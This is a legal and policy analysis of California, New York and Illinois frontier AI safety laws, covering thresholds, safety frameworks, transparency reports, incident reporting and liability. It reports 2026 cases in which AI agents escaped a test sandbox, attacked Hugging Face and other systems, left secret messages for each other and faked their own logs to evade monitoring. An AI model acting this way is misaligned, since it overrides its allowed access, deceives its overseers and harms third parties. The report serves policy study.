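# Transparency, audits and civil liability in frontier AI safety law

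## What frontier AI safety laws cover and the legal terms they use

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted them since September 2025. The laws address very large accidents and attacks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without anyone directing it.

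State frontier AI laws deal almost entirely with whether a company did what the statute requires, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. They leave the question of whether it must pay victims for harm it caused to older law on injury and compensation. A company that never publishes its plan breaks the statute even if its models hurt nobody, and a company may have been careless with a model that wipes a hospital's records even if it filed every document on time.

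California enacted the first of three state laws when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that bring it close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three laws to require outside audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the date for its audit and safety-framework duties.

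### Which models and companies fall within the laws

The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word. California's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a "foundation model" as a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general purposes and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, and 25,000 such chips would need about a month and a half.

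The count includes operations used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) or other material change the developer makes. A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, although neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

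A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. If a firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds a little training of its own, the altered model is still a frontier model, because the total includes the original training. It is less clear whether the firm is now a frontier developer, since the California definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the original developer is not responsible for a version that an unaffiliated person creates, and that person is a frontier developer only if they meet the definition with respect to the new version. On a narrow reading of that test, a lightly modified model has no frontier developer.

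The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory with no sales of its own is large if its parent company's revenue exceeds that amount. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it need not write a safety framework. The million-dollar penalties in all three laws also apply only to large frontier developers, so there is very little to enforce the start-up's duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies are big enough to fall under the California law.

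New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026) adds two limits: it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. California's SB 53 has no such territorial limit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this narrower reach could help the RAISE Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

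### A compute threshold when training gets cheaper

The threshold of 10^26 operations is based on the assumption that the most capable models take the most computing power to train. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. These models are also below the threshold under the statutory count, because Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

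The laws can still cover Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. A commenter in the same LessWrong thread guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. Most of the duties then apply only to the company's frontier models. Its safety framework has to cover them, a transparency report is due when it deploys one, and it must report incidents with them. California encourages but does not require the company to report incidents with a Claude model below the threshold. The exception is California's whistleblower chapter, which has its own definition of catastrophic risk and applies it to every foundation model, so a safety employee at a frontier developer can also report danger from a smaller model.

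Brookings describes a fear among critics of the threshold that companies would deliberately train to just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay below $500 million. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the threshold could miss dangerous models even if no company tries to evade it. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. The LessWrong commenter's rough numbers show how fast this can happen. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations and that year's improvements are worth a factor of three, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. Those inputs are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that a fixed threshold will cover a shrinking share of the models with a given dangerous capability.

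The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on computing power does well on the first two criteria because companies plan their training runs, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

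The alternatives also have problems. A test of dangerous capabilities measures something closer to what lawmakers care about, but the developer learns the result only after training. Kaplan considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, as a way for laboratories to pace their own progress, not as a legal threshold. It misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Covering companies instead of models would avoid most of these problems, because outsiders can check a company's revenue far more easily than its training logs. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the choice of companies among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. In November 2026 state officials went further and recommended baseline standards for all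 AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Any change to the California definitions needs a new act of the legislature.

### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a safety framework must address and, in part, which incidents a developer must report. All three states use the same definition, and each clause narrows or widens its scope.

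The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated and those too slight to matter. It must also arise from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This wording covers models that are not on sale, including those a company uses only internally and those stored on a server from which someone might steal them.

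The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the sole or main cause. The first version of the RAISE Act set a stricter causation test. It required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in it (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

To meet the definition, the harm must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. Property can be intangible, such as data, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. All of the harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helped fraudsters steal $2 billion through thousands of unconnected small scams would not meet the definition, even if the total was foreseeable.

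Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both harm that meets the threshold and at least one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which makes the definition look much broader than it is.

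The definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions. The first is information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not create a catastrophic risk by doing so. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

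The definition would cover a frontier model that runs unattended as a software agent, breaks into the control system of a regional power grid and destroys $1.4 billion worth of transformers, if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could attack such systems. Those test results would make the risk foreseeable and material. The other elements are also met, because the damage comes from one incident and exceeds the property damage threshold, and the conduct is a cyberattack without human oversight.

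*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack by an OpenAI model, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill as a state senator, regards the gap as a mistake. An unsupervised break-in fits the second kind of conduct, but if it injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, it is not a catastrophe under the statute, even if it is good evidence that a worse one could happen. The definition works tolerably as a list of what a developer should plan for, but it sets a very high threshold for telling the state that something has gone wrong.

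### Duties before harm and liability after it

A duty to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor applies before anything goes wrong. Lawmakers choose the precautions, and officials can enforce them even if no model has caused harm. Liability applies after someone suffers a loss and sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. The prospect of paying can still change what developers do beforehand, but they choose the precautions themselves. Duties do little when lawmakers pick the wrong precautions or when the law's definitions leave out a dangerous model. Liability has little effect if a victim cannot prove what caused the loss, or if the loss is more than the developer can pay.

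A *civil penalty* is money paid to the government for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. A restaurant with an expired hygiene permit pays one even if no diner fell ill. *Civil liability* is the obligation to compensate the people one has harmed, as when a driver who hits a parked car pays the owner for the repair. The state laws provide for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The attorney general has to sue to collect them, and none of the money would go to the victims of an AI-assisted attack.

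Whether a victim can recover damages from the developer depends partly on whether the court applies negligence or strict liability. *Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A grocer who leaves spilled oil on the floor all morning is liable to a customer who slips on it, but usually not if he mops it up at once. *Strict liability* applies regardless of care, so the owner of a pet tiger is liable for a mauling however strong the cage was. In an AI case, the parties would argue under negligence about whether the developer's testing and safeguards were good enough, and under strict liability mostly about causation and the amount of the loss. The legislative findings in both California and New York refer to developers "taking due care", which is the language of negligence, but the phrase appears in a statement of intent and does not give anyone a legal claim.

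A *private right of action* in a statute lets private persons sue over violations of that statute. Federal telemarketing law contains one, which lets a person who gets an illegal robocall sue the caller for $500. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action in their AI laws, and in California only the attorney general can sue for penalties. California does let safety employees sue on their own behalf if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

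All three laws contain a *savings clause*, a provision that leaves other law untouched, so victims keep any claims they already had. For example, if a city ordinance requiring landlords to fit smoke alarms has a savings clause, a tenant hurt in a fire can still sue a landlord whose alarms passed inspection. Under the clause in the AI laws, the new duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A victim can still sue a developer for negligence, but the clause doesn't make the suit easier to win.

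A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, a video site can avoid liability for pirated films its users upload if it promptly removes them when the owners complain. None of the state AI laws protects developers from victims' lawsuits in this way. The closest provision deals with overlapping regulation. State officials can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and does so, counts as complying with the state one. This protects it from the state's penalties but doesn't affect suits for damages. Illinois accepts a federal standard as a substitute only if that standard also requires independent audits.

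*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. States cannot cap airline ticket prices, for example, because Congress has barred them from regulating fares. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, and it overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A federal AI statute could displace only the duties that states impose on developers. A more broadly worded statute could also displace the state injury law that the savings clauses preserve, and victims would then lose the claims they have now.

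## Published safety frameworks and transparency reports

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires a large frontier developer to put in writing how it manages catastrophic risk, and then to do what it wrote. The developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The law firm Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the words "comply with" make the law more than a disclosure regime. If a developer writes that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and then skips the test for one model, it has broken the statute, although nothing in the statute requires that test.

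### Writing and changing a framework

Safety frameworks existed before the law. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The California legislature took over the practice because, according to its findings, not every developer was reporting consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 lists ten matters that a framework has to address:

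- how the developer uses national, international and industry standards;
- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies in response to those tests;
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
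- when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a changed model needs new disclosures;
- how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out;
- how it manages risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

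The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each of these, but the law does not specify standards or methods, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after the governor signed it.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that changes nothing is enough. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need the state's approval, and the act sets no waiting period. The act's wording apparently allows a developer to raise a risk threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new version on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March.

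### A thin answer and a full one

Two answers can differ widely on the fifth matter on the list, the use of third parties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, covers it in a short paragraph. Under that paragraph, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and this "may include" independent evaluators or stress tests of safeguards, so OpenAI could release its next model without any outside evaluator and still comply.

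Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate sections on how the company selects external reviewers, on when a review takes place and what access the reviewers get, and on what the review contains. These commitments are detailed enough for an outsider to compare them with what the company later does. But the policy is voluntary and is not the framework Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53.

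A company may do more than its framework promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the technical document that accompanied a coding model in February 2026, describes tests by two outside firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, and by US and British government institutes. OpenAI's framework is much more specific about capability thresholds. It sorts models' hacking ability into three tiers. The highest is for models that can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has not promised that anyone outside the company will check its assessment of a model against these tiers.

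### The transparency report for each model

A transparency report covers one model, whereas the framework covers a company's general approach. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report, which could fit on half a page, gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

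A large frontier developer must add to its transparency report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for the model, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put these in a system card, a technical document that laboratories already publish with a new model. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex goes well beyond a summary. It reports that the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, against about half for its predecessor, and that outside testers found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a safeguard on every test question, after 1,375 hours of searching.

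Deployment means making a model available to a third party, so the law requires no public report on a model that a company uses only internally. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The act does not define a "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case where this mattered, based on findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said Deep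 Think ran on the older model and the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which would mean that users had a frontier model for seven days before its documentation appeared.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A laboratory could reasonably redact the exact questions that led a model to describe how to culture a pathogen, but would find it harder to justify removing the model's overall score. The act does not provide for anyone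 to check redactions before publication.

### The ban on false and misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. The ban is not limited to the documents the act requires, so as worded it also applies to interviews and blog posts.

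An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. It protects a company that reports, after careful testing, that its model cannot help build a weapon, even if the tests later turn out to have missed something. It would probably not protect a chief executive who sincerely says the same thing without looking at any test results.

The exception applies only to statements. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation with no good-faith defence, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still break the law. The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

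Commentators disagree about how much the ban achieves without outside checks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no external party can verify its reports. But it argues that the incentives to mislead are likely to be weak, partly because published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. The strength of that deterrent depends on how likely someone is to discover the false claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and therefore to reach mostly egregious cases.

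### Promises without a minimum

The same group's November 2025 critique, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, raises the more basic objection that SB 53 holds developers to their commitments but does not require those commitments to be sufficient. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company could publish a framework under which it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The company can later drop a promise it finds inconvenient by publishing an updated policy. Even if a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the act does not require it to reduce that risk.

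The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that a page promising no effort to do this does not qualify. But a developer that gives each model one short test does have a protocol, however poor, and the act sets no standard by which a court could find it inadequate.

The rule may also discourage specific promises. A developer that commits to 200 hours of outside testing breaks the law if it stops at 150, but a violation is hard to prove if it commits only to outside testing "as appropriate". A company's lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer wording, even if its engineers intend to do all 200 hours.

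Lawmakers deliberately left out a minimum standard. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the same senator's earlier bill, which tried to prevent catastrophic harm through a fuller regulatory framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted SB 53 as a first step for California and objected mainly to copying it into federal law, because California's legislature can revise a weak law the next year, while Congress may take many years. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act as it stood before the 2026 amendments, when it required reasonable safeguards and prohibited developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

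Ziosi and colleagues replied to this kind of criticism in the November 2026 Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. They think SB 53 eases it by making companies disclose how they manage risk and on what evidence, which can inform later rules. They write that the act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Brookings also reads the law as a way to build an evidence base before regulating further. One of Ziosi's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the state-commissioned report that first proposed the approach, and has since joined Anthropic.

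This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but the minimum is admittedly missing, and the argument assumes that the gap is temporary. It also depends on frameworks containing something to learn from. A regulator who reads that OpenAI "may" consult experts learns little about which kinds of outside review work. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California still has to make, but the act gives no agency express power to prescribe it.

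Gallagher reports a different case for the law from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so the law's lack of prescription is a strength. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards but does not accept that the companies should write them instead. In US accounting, an independent board of experts sets the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board, but no comparable body exists for AI.

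### What developers published

Independent scores from just before SB 53 took effect give a baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after developers made voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

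The criteria come from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their methods. A score of 18% therefore means that a written framework falls far short of what those industries expect such a document to contain. It doesn't measure how much of the necessary safety work the company does. Even so, the law made companies follow documents of about this quality and did not require better ones.

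The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published about halfway through the law's first year, found some improvement. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and internal deployment, and Meta had published more detail on how it identifies risks. The institute still called on Google DeepMind to make its framework's thresholds measurable and to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

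Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for legal compliance while keeping an existing one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Gallagher considers the compliance framework significantly thinner because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

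OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 describes its own highest tier in almost the same words but does not require a halt. Its general rule is that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, which the company itself sets. If OpenAI kept developing a model at the highest level, it could break its voluntary policy without clearly breaking the one that the state can enforce. The ban on misleading statements may partly close this gap, since a public pledge to halt is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

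The split also limits what the law can do about weakened promises. Anthropic had welcomed SB 53 because it would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". In February 2026 the company dropped its core pledge to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. In the new policy, Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the overall level of risk depends on several developers and the old policy had bound one company whatever its rivals did. The pledge was in the voluntary policy, so the 30-day rule did not require that explanation. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have dropped it with much the same explanation.

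### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that this was the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that a High rating required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework, so the complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework.

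The dispute is about one table in that document. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the risk that such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI responded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have this autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

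The critics' reading fits the text better. The condition appears in the table's description of the risk, but the next column states the safeguard without it, so the condition does not naturally extend to the safeguard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also found the text unambiguous. OpenAI does have an argument based on purpose, since the table presents long-range autonomy as part of what makes a misaligned model dangerous.

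Even on OpenAI's reading, its evidence was thin. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. However, in the same document, OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of work. The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks, though. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of the model, but it acknowledged that this monitoring worked after the fact and would not have been an adequate safeguard against misalignment.

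Under SB 53, the case would depend on whether OpenAI complied with its framework, so an honest misreading would not be a complete defence. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. The legal framework that OpenAI published in May does not contain the disputed requirement.

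The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported no ruling or penalty over the February complaint. Johnston told Nolan that models that had worked unsupervised for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. He and Calvin also thought the models had probably reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development. Johnston acknowledged that this was open to dispute because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

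In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A month later the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation would be easier to prove than the February complaint, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

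In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53, and a court could decide the nuisance claim without ruling on what OpenAI's framework required in February.

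## Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

State officials decided that SB 53's duty to report a "critical safety incident" to the state did not apply to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the case "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public knows about the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

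### Four kinds of incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition. An event is a critical safety incident if:

- someone gets into, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

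Deception is the only type of incident that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. If a model escaped the developer's control and caused $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the incident would also fall outside the harm-based categories, because the threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion. The developer would have to report the loss of control if it caused any bodily injury, such as a broken arm.

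In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that a law requiring reports only of massive damage or loss of life gives the government little new information. They would also require reports of model theft and loss of control, even when no harm results.

### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

Only California's reporting duty was in force during 2026. The three states differ in how long a developer has to report an incident and in what starts that period.

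| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has | has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
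| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| First annual summary | from 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2028 | by 1 January 2029 |

Suppose that on a Monday engineers find altered logs that strongly suggest a model has deceived them, and they confirm the deception a week later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must report the incident by Thursday of the first week. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on the second Monday and has 15 days from then to report it.

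All of these reporting deadlines depend on the company noticing something. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report than one that catches problems early. The Illinois and New York wording reduces this problem a little, because the reporting period can start before the company has reached a firm conclusion.

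All three states give a developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the rule covers only critical safety incidents, and most of those involve harm that has already happened. Read literally, it would not apply to a developer that finds its model has coached a user who plans to release a pathogen tomorrow, though it would apply once the pathogen had injured its first victims and threatened more.

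A report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, on the states' reporting forms, whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still not know about the Hugging Face case after reading such a report, including how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to detect the breach and what it would change before resuming tests. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, learned more, but OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local reports that they could examine 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's office can make rules and may consider requiring further information after an incident.

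Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. Officials may share them with other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Officials must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. Legislators and the governor receive an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The acts do not expressly require the summary to be published, but the public records exemption covers only the underlying incident reports. California's first summary may have little in it if the Office of Emergency Services continues to read the definition as it did in August.

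### Which of the 2026 cases were reportable

No death or injury has been reported in the Hugging Face case, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had to report only if its models had deceived it within the meaning of the statute. Arnold and Llerena went through each element in July and found the answer unclear, because they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task.

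That changed in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log that the developer relies on almost certainly counts as a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring.

The exclusion for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI either. The statute excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. This wording is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests, which describes the statute as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation the company was running.

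The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the incident far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss, and they point out that most improvements in capability increase risk to some extent. But the statutory test is what the behaviour demonstrates, and an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control combines two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. Given the August findings, the case for reporting is stronger than the case against, though a court could still rule either way. Snow had spoken before those findings came out. The Office of Emergency Services did not change its position afterwards, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident.

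Anthropic's cases are easier. The company disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September 2026 review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Without deception or injury, SB 53 did not require a report. Some of the models may also have been below the 10^26 threshold, given what Kaplan disclosed in December about the company's training runs. But Anthropic itself made the finding that nothing was concealed, and SB 53 does not provide for anyone to check such a finding before the company decides whether it has to report.

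Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover similar intrusions by Meta's models, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. A lawsuit by four nonprofits lists more events, including an attempted hack of the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). None of these events involved an injury, as the complaint describes them. In the false report, the model deceived the police, but the statute counts only deception of the developer.

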